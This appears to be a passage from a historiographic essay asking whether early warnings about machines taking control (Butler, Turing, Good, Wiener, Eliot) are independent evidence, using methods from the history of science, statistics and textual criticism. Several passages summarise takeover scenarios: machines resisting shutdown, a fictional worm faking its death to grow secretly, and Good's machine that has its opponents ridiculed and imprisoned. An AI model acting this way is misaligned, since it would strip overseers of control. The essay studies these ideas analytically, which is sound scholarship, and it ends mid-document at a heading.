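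The test requires someone to say what the central message was, and people disagree about that too. Kalecki opened a 1933 article with the claim that profits equal what capitalists spend on consumption and investment. Whether he anticipated Keynes depends on what one thinks Keynes's central message was. *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* describes several German economists who anticipated Keynesian theories and applied them before Keynes's book appeared, then rejected parts of the book when they read it. Patinkin's test excludes them because their central message differed from Keynes's, even though they had used much the same ideas first.

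Katzir found similar cases in physics. Between the late 1810s and the 1840s, before anyone had stated the conservation of energy as a law, scientists including Augustin Fresnel and Faraday used the principle that nobody can get power out of nothing to obtain new results about light and electricity. They hardly presented the principle as a claim in its own right, but relying on an idea to get results arguably shows more confidence in it than only announcing it.

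Merton worried about the opposite mistake of finding too much in old texts. In the late 1960s he distinguished three degrees of likeness. In a true rediscovery, the two formulations are equivalent. An anticipation overlaps with the later idea, but its author did not draw the same implications. An adumbration only dimly foreshadows the later idea. Merton used the term "adumbrationism" for the habit of hunting for faint resemblances and presenting them as discoveries. The habit is easy to fall into because a reader who knows the later theory will see it in sentences whose authors meant nothing like it.

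Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, encourages this kind of reading. Its 1977 entry covers *The Adolescence of P-1*, Thomas Ryan's novel about a computer worm that improves its intelligence and fakes its death so that it can grow in secret. Muehlhauser files the novel under "convergent instrumental goals" and "the treacherous turn", and refers readers to Bostrom's work from some 35 years later for both. The labels fit the plot well enough, but Bostrom claimed that machines with almost any goal would tend to behave like this, and a story about one such machine doesn't make that general claim.

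The entry on von Neumann is a weaker case. In 1949 he said that above a certain level of complexity, automata could produce others more complex than themselves, and that the process could become "explosive". Muehlhauser thinks this came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. But the quoted passage is about complexity and reproduction, and von Neumann does not warn that anyone is in danger. It is at best an adumbration, or faint foreshadowing, of the AI control concern.

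### Six component claims

One way to avoid both mistakes is to divide the AI control concern into separate claims and look for each one in each text. A dash in the table means that the text's best-known passages do not contain the claim. The author may still have believed it or stated it elsewhere.

| Component claim | Butler 1863 | Turing 1951 | Good 1959 | Wiener 1960 | Good 1965 | Good 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
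| Machines may surpass people | Yes | Yes | Yes | In some respects | Yes | Yes |
| Improvement may feed on itself | — | In part | Yes | — | Yes | — |
| Machines may take control or displace people | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | In part | Yes |
| A machine may carry out its instructions in ways its makers did not want | — | — | — | Yes | — | — |
| Switching it off may fail | Yes, because people depend on it | — | — | Yes, because it acts too fast | — | Yes, because it prevents them |
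| People should act now | Destroy all machines | — | Give machines the right aim | Understand machines before relying on them | Build one early | Discuss safeguards |

Butler, Turing and Good all wrote that machines may surpass people and take over, though they pictured the result differently. Butler's article predicts that people will live on as the machines' domestic animals, and will probably be better off than before. In 1959 Good thought the outcome might be utopia or extermination. Turing expected machines to take control but didn't describe what would follow. Wiener knew of a draughts program that had learned to beat the man who wrote it, but his claim was narrower. He thought machines might act so fast that their owners would lose control while remaining nominally in charge. He compared such a machine to a clever Greek slave in ancient Rome, who must often have ended up running his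 master's life.

Only Good stated in full the claim that improved machines may make further improvements to machines. Butler assumed that people would do the improving, and wrote that "we are daily giving them greater power". Turing came closer when he imagined machines sharpening their wits by talking to each other, but he did not suggest in his lecture that they would design better machines.

Only Wiener made the claim about instructions. He illustrated it with "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story about a couple who wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for the death of their son. He feared that a machine trained on war games might win on points in a way the country would not survive. Good seems to have been less worried about this in 1959, when he wrote that the important thing was to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands*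 (1947) had already imagined how almost exactly that aim could go wrong. Its machines are directed to serve people and guard them from harm, so they interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists.

The claim that switching a machine off may fail appears in three of the texts only because it is loose enough to cover three different ideas. Butler argued that if people found they could not destroy their machines, this would prove they were already enslaved. Wiener had in mind a machine that finishes its task before anyone has the information to intervene. In 1970, Good described a machine that defends itself. It might recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid and later replace them with robots, and it might have its opponents ridiculed and eventually imprisoned. Only Good's text contains the narrower claim that the machine will act to stop people from switching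 it off. Turing, by contrast, suggested in a 1951 BBC talk that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power.

The authors agreed least about what to do. Butler wanted people to destroy every machine. Good opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and five years later he called for an association to consider the consequences. Butler, Wiener and Good all believed that people should do something, whereas Turing recommended nothing when he made his remark about control.

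How many of the four held the same idea depends on how the idea is defined. If it is that machines may surpass people and take control, Butler, Turing and Good stated it outright and Wiener came close. If it is all six claims together, none of them stated it, although Good's three papers together contain five. Both counts are defensible, but a count based on the loose definition cannot be used to support a conclusion that depends on the strict one. Butler, Turing and Good agreed that machines may take over, but this doesn't support the claim that machines will carry out instructions in unwanted ways, because none of them made that claim in these texts.

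Patinkin's test shortens the list further. Butler's article was entirely about the supremacy of machines, and Wiener's was mainly about the danger of giving them the wrong purpose. But Turing's remark about control comes at the very end of a lecture that mainly argued that machines could be made to think. Good's 1959 passage is an aside in a lecture on automata, and most of his 1965 paper is about how to build the machine. In his 1970 paper, he gave the discussion of safeguards as his main reason for raising the subject. Butler's article, Wiener's article and Good's 1970 paper therefore pass, but they had three different messages, which only a very loose description could combine into one.

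Patinkin's standard is probably too strict for counting witnesses, because he was deciding who deserved credit for a theory. If a doctor mentions during an appointment about something else that a mole looks cancerous, that is still a medical opinion, and the patient would be foolish to ignore it. A passing remark deserves less weight than a considered one, though, because a single sentence gives little sign of how hard its author thought about it.

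### Whether the authors meant it

A witness also has to believe what he says, and Butler seems not to have. He had reworked his 1863 article into a chapter of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which some critics took as mockery of Darwin's *Origin of Species*. In the letter published as *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, Butler assured Darwin that it was not. He called the idea that machines were about to supplant the human race an "obviously absurd theory", which he had first developed "for mere fun" and "without a particle of serious meaning". In the novel he used it to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurdity plausible. He said his target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion*, an eighteenth-century defence of Christianity. He had not explained this earlier partly because doing so would have made the argument less plausible, and he was counting on its plausibility to help the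 book.

Butler admired Darwin, so in apologising for the joke he may have exaggerated how little he meant by it. But his other work supports the letter. In 1865 he published a second article in the same New Zealand newspaper, which described machines as extra limbs of the human body rather than rivals of the human race. He had argued both sides within two years, so he was probably playing with the idea. He is also not known to have acted on his call to destroy every machine.

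George Eliot distanced herself from the idea even more. *AI Doomerism in 1879*, a post on LessWrong, reprints a chapter from her last book in which the narrator, Theophrastus, argues with his friend Trost about the future of machines. Theophrastus suggests that machines may eventually feed, repair and reproduce themselves, and that natural selection "must drive men altogether out of the field". (Whether Eliot borrowed this from Butler is a separate question.) Trost replies that machines are only extensions of the human body and would stop when people did. Theophrastus insists that his conclusion follows from the premises. When Trost angrily asks whose premises they are, Theophrastus disowns them, saying, "Nobody really holds them." He compares them to walking on one's head for a show, and real belief to running from an explosion.

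The two disclaimers differ slightly. Butler told Darwin that arguments like his own depend on "distortion", so he thought the reasoning was flawed. Theophrastus thinks the reasoning is fine and denies only that anybody believes the premises. He is also a fictional character, and Eliot does not directly state her own view in the chapter.

His remark about the explosion suggests a practical test, which is whether the author did anything that a person who believed the warning would do. Good passes because he tried to start an association. The same paper contains a joke about a machine that has its opponents mocked as "Ludditeniks", so a light tone does not prove that an author was insincere. Turing's case is less clear. He believed that machines would think one day, but his sentence about control is a conditional, in a lecture that assumed thinking machines "for the sake of argument". Three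 of the thirteen entries in Muehlhauser's timeline consist only of the plot of a play or a story, and an author who invents a plot has not predicted that it will happen.

Two people can also assert an idea with very different degrees of confidence. In the discussion below the post on Eliot, one commenter pointed out that somebody in the nineteenth century could easily have seen that a machine takeover was possible, whereas many people now say that it is probable. The commenter argued that if the main reasons for expecting disaster were already available then, the technical details of present-day AI can't be what really convinces people. Another commenter replied that Leonardo da Vinci believed in flying machines without understanding aerodynamics. Nobody would conclude that the Wright brothers' confidence in their aeroplane had nothing to do with its technical details. That is a good answer,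 but it also means that Leonardo and the Wrights don't count as witnesses to the same claim, since he thought that a flying machine was possible and they thought that the one they had built would fly.

The reasoning in *Erewhon* may be good even if Butler was joking. But the argument from independence depends on how many people judged the warning to be right, and Butler told Darwin that he judged it absurd. Taken at his word, he counts as a dissenter, though not a very weighty one, since in the same letter he described himself as incapable of forming a scientific opinion worth a moment's consideration.

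Butler and Eliot could still be counted among everyone who thought of the idea, whether or not they believed it. A high count would suggest that the idea comes easily to people who think about machines, which is much weaker than evidence that it is true. Many inventors have thought of perpetual motion machines, but by the end of the eighteenth century most natural philosophers were convinced that such machines were impossible. The named authors who believed the warning now begin with Turing in 1951. This excludes Butler and Eliot, who lived before electronic computers and had looked like the best evidence that the worry did not originate among the people who built them.

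## Independence: separate origins and separate evidence

From Turing onwards, the people who warned about machines could have read or met one another, so it matters whether they were independent. Two authors can be independent in the origins of their warnings but not in their evidence, or the reverse.

Two authors have separate origins if neither got the idea from the other or from a common source, such as an earlier book or a shared teacher. This is a historical question that a letter or diary might settle. They have separate evidence if they base the idea on different observations or arguments, so that one mistake would not mislead both. Checking this requires examining their reasons.

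Suppose two newspapers print the same news agency's report that a star has a faint companion. Their stories have neither separate origins nor separate evidence, so someone who has read one learns nothing more about the star from the other.

Two astronomers who have never heard of each other use the same telescope, ten years apart, and both report that a bright star has a companion. Their reports have separate origins, but both depend on the same lens. If the lens has a flaw that puts a ghost image beside bright stars, it will have misled them both.

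A student hears about the companion from her teacher, one of these astronomers. She checks whether the star moves slightly back and forth, as it would if something were pulling on it, and reports that it does. The origin is shared because she got the idea from her teacher, but her evidence is separate because a ghost image in a lens cannot make a star wobble. However, she knew what she was supposed to find and may have been less careful than she would have been with an unwelcome result. If a stranger who knew nothing of the teacher or the telescope had made the same measurement, both the origin and the evidence would be separate.

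### Four causal patterns

Two authors, A and B, can come to agree in four ways:

| Pattern | How A and B come to agree | Separate origins? | Separate evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transmission | B gets the idea from A | No | Only if B finds new grounds for it |
| Common source | Both get the idea from an earlier text, person or event | No | Only if at least one finds new grounds for it |
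| Common evidence | Each works the idea out alone, but from the same observations or assumptions | Yes | No |
| No link | Each works the idea out alone, from different observations and arguments | Yes | Yes |

A common source, unlike common evidence, already contains the idea. In a 1959 lecture, Good said that machines could design better machines, so two people who took the claim from that lecture have a common source. The news that a draughts program had learned to beat its programmer contained no warning, so two people who each drew one from it would have separate origins but common evidence.

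The patterns apply to each component claim separately. An author might borrow Turing's claim that machines will outstrip people, but work out independently why such machines would resist being switched off.

### Reichenbach's principle of the common cause

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated a general principle behind these patterns in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. Hofer-Szabó's *The Reichenbachian Common Cause* quotes the short version: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause". When both lamps in a room go out at once, people check the fuse rather than assume that two bulbs happened to fail together.

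The full version concerns events that occur together more often than they would by chance, so that P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B). Reichenbach held that either one of the events causes the other or some earlier event C causes both. If C is the whole explanation, A and B are unrelated once C is taken into account:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

The vertical bar means "given". The same equation has to hold when C does not happen. In Reichenbach's terms, C "screens off" A from B.

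Reichenbach's example was a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives illustrative figures. Suppose the food is bad one night in ten, and each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill when it is bad and a 10% chance when it is not. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but in fact both are ill on 7.3%. For someone who already knows whether the food was bad, learning that the leading man is ill does not change the probability that the leading lady is.

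If both are ill tonight, the probability that the food was bad is about 88% rather than 100%, because they sometimes fall ill separately on the same night. The principle therefore applies to a pattern over many nights and cannot establish what happened on one of them. Agreement between two particular authors is more like a single night, so a historian needs records, like those that exist for recipes, to find out whether one borrowed from the other. British fish and chips and Japanese tempura both seem to go back to a dish of the Moors in medieval Spain and Portugal, which Sephardic Jews took to Britain and Portuguese traders took to Japan. The encyclopedia does not treat this as an instance of Reichenbach's principle, because it involves no probabilities.

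Things can also rise together without a common cause. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both been rising for centuries, so years with high water tend to have expensive bread. If warnings from engineers and philosophers both became more frequent after 1950, that alone would not show that the two groups were connected.

The principle also helps explain why agreement can be evidence. If the star has a companion, the companion is a common cause of every accurate report of it. The AI control concern is harder to fit into this scheme because a machine takeover that has not happened cannot have caused a warning in 1951. But a falling barometer can predict a storm that has not happened yet, because a drop in air pressure causes both. For the warnings, the equivalent of air pressure would be some fact about machines or their goals that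 authors could already recognise and that would make a later takeover likely.

A flawed lens is also a common cause. When two events have two common causes, knowing about one cause still leaves the events correlated through the other. This suggests a more exact definition of separate evidence. Two authors have separate evidence if, for someone who already knows whether the claim is true, learning that one author asserted it should not make it more likely that the other did. Suppose we learn that the star has no companion. If someone saw one anyway through the old telescope, other users of that telescope are more likely to have seen it too, so they do not have separate evidence. That sighting should not change anyone's guess about what the student found, as long as she measured honestly.

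### Galton's problem

Anthropologists met the same difficulty when they began to count customs. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), the English anthropologist Edward Tylor compared the marriage customs of roughly 350 peoples. More than thirty of these peoples named parents after their children. A missionary in Africa, for example, became "father of Mary" after his daughter. Fourteen of the peoples with this custom also required a husband to avoid his wife's relatives, whereas chance might have produced four. Tylor took coincidences like this as a sign that customs depend on causes that act on all of humankind.

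The statistician Francis Galton, who heard Tylor present the work, objected that some of these peoples might have got their customs from a common source, which would make them copies of one original. If the fourteen had inherited both customs from two ancestral peoples, Tylor had only two independent cases, and he would also have had to recalculate the expected figure of four. Researchers now call this Galton's problem, and the same problem arises in counting the authors who warned about machines.

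In *The Science of Culture* (1871), Tylor recalled a historian asking him why anyone should trust travellers' tales about distant customs. He answered that accident and fraud become hard to believe when separate witnesses, such as a Jesuit in Brazil and a Methodist in Fiji, describe similar rites, especially if they lived a century apart and the later one had never heard of the earlier. He added that the odder the report, the less likely it is that several people got it wrong in the same way.

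But a few pages later he complained that people had used his collections of beliefs to prove that the beliefs were true. He wrote that the same reasoning would prove that the earth is flat and that a nightmare is a visit from a demon. The two passages are consistent. The missionaries watched different people on different continents, so they were unlikely to make the same mistake. People in many countries thought the earth was flat because the ground looks flat from almost everywhere. Even if they reached the belief separately, they all relied on the same misleading evidence.

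We cannot tell from the similarity of two customs alone how they came to be similar. Franz Boas described in *The Limitations of the Comparative Method* how anthropologists had once treated such similarities as certain proof of historical connection, and how a new school then attributed the same similarities to the uniform working of the human mind.

In *Two Solutions to Galton's Problem*, Naroll (1961) looked for a way to tell the explanations apart. He took societies along two overland routes by which customs could have spread, and discarded repeats that lay too close together. He also allowed for cases where both history and usefulness play a part. A people may copy a neighbour's custom and keep it because it works, much as the student took a claim from her teacher and kept it because her own measurement supported it.

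Treating related cases as independent can produce false discoveries. In *Parasites and politics* (2018), Bromham, Hua and colleagues used data on 50 countries to recheck earlier findings that parasites shape human culture. Links between parasites and authoritarianism, democracy and the number of languages became weak or disappeared once they corrected for how closely related the cultures were and how near they were to each other. They point out that an analysis without such corrections assumes that the Netherlands is no more likely to resemble Belgium than Zimbabwe. Counting each author who warned about machines as a separate piece of evidence similarly assumes that Bostrom was no more likely to agree with Yudkowsky than with Wiener.

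Nearby cultures can resemble each other even when neither copied the other, because they share much of their environment, as Bromham and Yaxley (2023) explain in *Neighbours and relatives*. Two villages may separately adopt the same custom because they have the same weather. Two authors who never met are neighbours in this sense if they worked with similar computers in the same decade.

### Convergence and common descent

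Biologists call a feature convergent when it evolved separately in different species rather than being inherited from a common ancestor. Convergent features provide more evidence about why a trait evolves than inherited ones do, because each is a separate trial. *Comparative Analysis of Convergent Jellyfish Eyes Reveals Extensive Differences in Expression* (2025) describes them as "natural replicates" and reports that jellyfish alone have evolved eyes at least nine times.

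But it can be hard to say what counts as a separate origin. *The new biology* (2007) describes an influential 1977 publication that concluded light-sensing cells had evolved practically from scratch between 40 and 65 times. In the 1990s, researchers discovered that mutations in versions of the same gene, called *Pax-6* in vertebrates, cause similar eye defects in fruit flies, mice and humans. Several other genes turned out to be shared too. Lens proteins, however, often became part of the eye relatively recently. So only some parts of eyes have a common origin.

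According to *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* (2012), insects and vertebrates inherited the gene from a common ancestor, and each lineage later used it in eyes of its own. Ideas can have a similar history. Two authors may both have grown up with stories about servants who turn on their masters, and still have separately built their own arguments about machines on that shared theme.

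How closely two species are related also affects how they evolve the same trait. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* (2015) cites research in which lineages that had been separated for longer were less likely to have evolved a trait by the same genetic route. This is only a tendency, and *The probability of genetic parallelism and convergence in natural populations* (2012) notes that close relatives sometimes evolve the same trait through different genes, and distant ones through the same genes. By analogy, two pupils of one teacher who separately reach a conclusion are more likely to have used the same argument than two strangers from different fields, but someone has to read their arguments to find out whether they did.

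### Independence as a matter of degree

As Merton recognised, nobody works in complete isolation. Two authors usually share much of their schooling, many stories and often a language. If any overlap disqualified them, the word "independent" would have no use. A gap in time does not guarantee independence either. Butler died ten years before Turing was born, but Turing still cited Butler's *Erewhon*.

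Shared background makes two authors less independent only if it could have given them the claim itself or a mistake in it. Most of what two educated people have in common could do neither. Readers of *Frankenstein* could get from it the idea that a creation may turn on its maker, but hardly the idea that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. Two of its readers may therefore be nearly independent about self-improvement but much less so about machines taking control. A shared assumption can matter as much as a shared book. If two authors both wrongly assume that a cleverer machine will always get its way against less clever people, they will make the same mistake. Statisticians can estimate how many fully independent sources a partly overlapping group is worth, but only after somebody has judged how large the overlap is.

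Separate origins matter most to historians. If a letter proved that Leibniz had copied the calculus from Newton's manuscripts, the calculus would no longer count as a multiple discovery, though its theorems would be just as sound. Someone deciding what to believe has more use for separate evidence. Suppose a computer scientist learned of the AI control concern from Bostrom's book and later saw a machine resist being switched off in an experiment Bostrom knew nothing about. The computer scientist would have borrowed the idea but would have new evidence for it.

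A reader who borrows an argument and checks it carefully, but adds nothing to it, is a harder case. Competent people who looked for a gap in Bostrom's reasoning and found none provide some evidence that it has no obvious gap, as referees do for a mathematical proof. They provide hardly any evidence for his premises if they took those from him too.

Where an author got an idea is a useful clue even for someone who cares only about whether the idea is true. An author who reached it alone must have had some reason for it, while one who borrowed it may simply have trusted the source. But a historian would list the two astronomers as independent and the student as a follower, even though the student is the better source on whether the star has a companion.

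## Signs of borrowing: citations, contact, wording, funding and venues

Usually nobody recorded whether one writer got an idea from another, so a historian has to work from six kinds of trace: citations, personal contact, the dates and places at which a text was available, wording and examples, funding, and shared venues such as conferences. These traces help to show whether two warnings had separate origins, but not whether the writers had separate evidence.

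### Citations

The obvious place to start looking for borrowing is in the later author's references, acknowledgements and interviews. If she names an earlier author, she had heard of him by the time she wrote, but she may have had the idea first and found him afterwards, as scientists often do when they search the literature before publishing. Turing's mention of *Erewhon* shows that he knew Butler's novel, but not that he got the idea of machines taking control from it.

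A citation doesn't prove that the author read the work. In 2003 Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury studied misprints in references to a physics paper. Of about 4,300 citations, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one appeared 78 times. Seventy-eight people are unlikely to have made the same mistake separately, so most of them had presumably copied the reference from someone else's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that only about a fifth of those who cite a paper have read it. Still, people who copy a reference have usually seen a summary of the work, which may be enough to pass on the main idea.

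A missing citation is much weaker evidence. Lusinchi writes in *Chapter and Verse* that scholars had no explicit standards for citing sources until recently and cited them inconsistently. His case study of poor referencing is a 1938 paper by Merton, who later became the leading authority on who discovered what. Novelists, journalists and people giving radio talks had even less reason to list their sources.

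When an idea becomes common knowledge, people also stop citing whoever thought of it, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation." Cosmologists constantly use Einstein's theory of relativity but rarely cite his paper. A missing citation is therefore the weakest evidence of independence when an idea is well known, which is also when people are most likely to have borrowed it.

Sometimes, though, an author doesn't cite a predecessor because the author has never heard of them. *Re-inventing Willis*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, traces a handful of mathematical models that scientists kept reinventing. In the 1920s the statistician Udny Yule worked out how the sizes of biological genera of the same age should vary. Other researchers published the same result in 1992 and 2000, using far more complicated mathematics. This suggests they worked independently, because someone who had seen Yule's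 short derivation would be unlikely to publish a longer one. Another of the models, the branching process, dates from the mid-nineteenth century, and scientists have rediscovered it at least six times.

### Forgotten sources

Asking the author is an imperfect solution, because people forget where they got their ideas. In cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism, a memory returns without its source and feels like a new thought. As a child, Helen Keller published a story that closely resembled one by Margaret Canby. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) quotes her explanation that somebody had once read Canby's story to her and that, long after she had forgotten it, "it came back to me so naturally that I never suspected" its origin. Mark Twain defended her and said he had had many similar experiences, but her biographer Joseph Lash was less convinced. Their disagreement is hard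 to settle because honest forgetting and deliberate concealment look much the same to other people.

The US Office of Research Integrity warns that even the most ethical authors can take other people's ideas in this way. A sincere claim to have thought of something alone therefore shows only that the author remembers no source. The claim is stronger evidence of independence if the author made it at the time, and stronger still if someone who was there confirms it, as Max Newman did when he told Church that Turing had worked without supervision.

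Scientists' memories can also be self-serving. Merton found that biographies that describe a scientist as indifferent to credit often recount a fight over credit a few pages later. One book about the surgeon William Halsted quotes Harvey Cushing's description of him as "indifferent to matters of priority". About twenty pages later, it prints a letter in which Halsted claimed to have anticipated all of a rival's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic.

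### Personal contact

The same letter shows how an idea can pass between two people and leave no trace in the borrower's work. Halsted wrote that he had shown the surgeon Anton Wölfler in Vienna how to use cocaine. Wölfler had called it useless in surgery, but before Halsted left the city, Wölfler published an enthusiastic newspaper article about it that did not mention Halsted. We have only Halsted's account of this. Without the letter, a historian might have listed the two surgeons as independent.

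Evidence of contact includes letters, visits, shared employers or teachers, and mutual friends. Contact proves that one author could have learned from the other, but people in the same field meet constantly without borrowing any particular idea. A letter that sets out the claim is strong evidence, while a photograph of two people at the same dinner is almost no evidence. Contact also doesn't show who influenced whom. Watson's *The Double Helix* describes a quarrel over credit inside the Cavendish Laboratory at Cambridge. Merton (1970), in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, attributed the quarrel to the difficulty of saying where an idea came from when colleagues talk all day, and perhaps to a little cryptomnesia.

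Finding no contact between two authors proves little unless the surviving records are very good, because conversations usually leave no record. The Office of Research Integrity describes a researcher, Gilchrist, who was developing a theory of how people perceive lightness. In a casual discussion, his colleague Robinson gave him insights so important that he felt obliged to credit them. Without that credit, readers would not know about the conversation. An idea can also pass between two authors who never met, through a common friend.

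### Timing and access

Dates can rule out borrowing more clearly than any other evidence. An author can't have borrowed from a text that did not yet exist, or from one in a language that neither she nor anyone around her could read. So a historian checks when a text appeared, where it was sold, who translated it and when, and whether the later author used a library that held it.

Publication dates can mislead in both directions. Manuscripts often circulate for years before publication. Merton recounts that the seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle so feared what he called "philosophical robbery" from his unpublished papers that the editor of the first English scientific journal promised authors fast publication to protect their claims. A text may also have been in print for decades without anyone in the later author's circle having heard of it.

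The best evidence of whether a later author borrowed an idea is a dated record of that author's own thinking. Before he wrote about machines, Norbert Wiener raced the French mathematician Georges Bouligand to a result in potential theory. Bouligand submitted his results to the French Academy in a sealed envelope one day before Wiener sent his own note. The envelope dated Bouligand's result and made it practically certain that Wiener had not read it. People who warn about machines do not usually leave sealed records, so historians have to rely on diaries, drafts and letters.

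### Newton and Leibniz

The most famous dispute over whether one discoverer had seen another's work concerned the calculus. Newton had worked out his version, the method of fluxions, by the end of 1666 but published no full account until 1704. Leibniz published his version in 1684, and Newton's supporters accused him of having taken it from Newton's unpublished work.

They were right that Leibniz had seen some of Newton's work. In 1676 Newton sent Leibniz two letters about mathematics through the secretary of the Royal Society. That October Leibniz visited London, where the mathematician John Collins showed him a manuscript Newton had written in 1669. In 1712 the Royal Society set up a committee to judge the dispute, and it found for Newton. Newton was the society's president, and according to Merton he packed the committee with his supporters and directed everything it did. He later wrote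 an anonymous preface to its report, quoting the legal maxim that nobody is a proper witness in his own cause.

Leibniz's defence rests on his notebooks, which scholars published in the nineteenth century. In pages dated October and November 1675, about a year before he read the manuscript in London, he was using the integral sign and working out how to calculate with it. In his surviving notes on the manuscript, he copied passages about infinite series but nothing about the calculus, presumably because he already had a calculus of his own. Newton's second letter was not much help either, because Newton had hidden its central statement in an anagram that nobody could decipher without already knowing what it said.

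Newton and Leibniz also used different notation, and Newton thought of quantities that flow through time, whereas Leibniz thought of sums and differences of tiny quantities. These differences alone would be weak evidence, because a borrower could have put Newton's ideas into his own terms. The notebooks are the main reason historians now accept that Leibniz reached the calculus independently. He might still have picked up a hint earlier, since he had visited London in 1673 and had heard about some of Newton's results on series. But the access to Newton's work that his accusers could prove came too late to explain the discovery.

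### Wording and examples

Scholars who study ancient manuscripts have the most developed method for detecting copying. In an Oxford manuscript of the *Discourses* of the Greek philosopher Epictetus, a stain makes several words on one page illegible. All the other known manuscripts omit those words or leave a gap. Scribes working from a different original would have had the words, so editors concluded that all the other manuscripts descend from the Oxford one.

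Damage to a text can reveal copying because the same damage is unlikely to occur twice independently. Passages that two scribes both copied correctly don't show whether one copied from the other, since any accurate manuscript would contain them. Some shared errors are also weaker evidence than others. Scribes often skipped from one occurrence of a word to the next and left out everything in between, so two of them could easily have done this separately at the same place.

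The German classicist Paul Maas also described a kind of error that can prove independence. If one manuscript has a gap that no later scribe could have filled by guessing, a manuscript without the gap cannot descend from it. A similar test for ideas is less reliable. If a later author did not repeat an earlier author's tempting mistake, that favours independence, but a careful borrower might have corrected it.

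Courts have to make the same kind of judgment about copyright. Under American law, someone who independently writes a song that already exists has not infringed its copyright. A plaintiff who cannot prove copying directly usually has to show that the defendant had access to the original and that the two works are similar in ways that suggest copying. In 1976 a judge ruled that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" had copied the Chiffons' "He's So Fine", a number-one hit in 1963. Both songs repeat the same two short phrases in the same unusual pattern, and they share an ornamental note at one point. The judge found that Harrison had copied the song subconsciously, not deliberately. If the judge was right, the case is another example of cryptomnesia.

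A case about telephone directories shows even better why odd details matter more than general likeness. A telephone company in Kansas included some invented subscribers in its directory as a trap. A rival's directory turned out to contain 1,309 listings identical to the company's, of which four were invented. The 1,305 real listings proved little, because anyone who did the research honestly could have found the same names and numbers. The four invented ones could only have come from the company's directory. (The rival still won in the Supreme Court in 1991, because names and numbers are facts that anybody may use.)

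True statements about machines are like the real subscribers. If machines may in fact surpass people, two careful authors could each have noticed this independently. An odd example is more like an invented subscriber. Bostrom imagined a machine that turns the whole earth into paper clips because making them is its only goal. Someone who uses paper clips to make the same point has very probably met his example, directly or through someone else. But an author who compares a machine to a genie that grants wishes too literally may have taken the comparison from the *Arabian Nights*.

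### Working out the odds

The strength of a detail depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the hypothesis is that the later author borrowed. The rule for updating is

odds after seeing the detail = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a historian initially puts the odds of borrowing at 1 to 10. She then finds a detail that appears in 50% of borrowed treatments of the idea but only 1% of unborrowed ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.50/0.01, or 50, so the new odds are 50 to 10, or 5 to 1. The probability of borrowing has risen from 9% to 83%.

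At odds of 1 to 10, the later author would have borrowed in 100 of 1,100 such cases and worked independently in the other 1,000. The detail would appear in 50 of the borrowed cases and 10 of the independent ones. Among the 60 cases with the detail, borrowing would therefore be five times as common as independence.

If the detail is missing, the ratio is 0.50/0.99, and the odds fall only to about 1 to 20. Finding the detail therefore multiplies the odds by fifty, while not finding it only about halves them. Most signs of borrowing are lopsided in this way, because many people who borrow an idea leave out its most distinctive details. A shared broad theme is much weaker evidence. If it appears in 90% of borrowed treatments and 60% of unborrowed ones, finding it multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

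The 1% figure matters most in this calculation, and it is the one historians are least likely to know. If the detail actually appears in 10% of unborrowed treatments, perhaps because the story behind it was widely known at the time, the odds rise only to 1 to 2. Two details that usually appear together, such as a genie and three wishes, should be counted as one, so they can't each multiply the odds by fifty. Even a very odd detail shows only that two texts are connected, since both authors could have taken it from a third text.

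### Funding

Funding can lead people to an idea or help them spread one they already had. To help tell which, a historian compares the dates of an author's grants, salaries and fees with the date the author first stated the idea. If an organisation that promotes the idea was already paying the author, the money may have led to the statement, for example by drawing her to the subject. If the money came later, it can't have given her the idea, though it may have helped spread it by paying for students, travel and publicity.

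Even funding that came before a publication may not have shaped its conclusion, because funders look for people who already agree with them. In 1965 the American sugar industry's research foundation commissioned nutritionists at Harvard to review research on diet and heart disease. Their review, published in 1967, put most of the blame on fat. The industry appears to have bought this conclusion, but some historians have objected that the Harvard group had been pointing to fat before the commission. The relevant date is therefore when an author first expressed the idea, which may be years before the publication that made her known for it.

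The prospect of funding can influence a paper even if the money comes later, since a researcher who knows what a rich foundation likes may write the paper first and get the grant afterwards. An author with no funding could still have borrowed the idea from a library book, so finding no suspicious funding rules out only one way the idea could have reached her.

### Shared venues

Two authors who never corresponded may have attended the same conference, subscribed to the same mailing list or belonged to the same institute. A mailing list's archive can be particularly useful because its messages are dated, so a historian can check whether the claim appeared there before the author first stated it, and whether the author replied. An author who argued about the claim on the list knew of it, but a subscription alone does not prove this because a subscriber may have deleted the messages unread.

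People go to a conference about a danger when they are already worried about it, so it is often unclear whether the conference caused the worry. The historian should therefore compare when the author first attended with when she first stated the concern, much as with funding. An author who attended none of these events may still have read what their participants wrote.

Joint statements are poor evidence of how their signers came to their views. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Hinton and Russell. A signature shows that someone agreed with the statement but not how they came to agree, and nearly all the signers had no part in writing it. Before the statement appeared, an author who made the same comparison would have given a small clue about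 what she had read, but since then anyone who follows the news could have picked up the comparison.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

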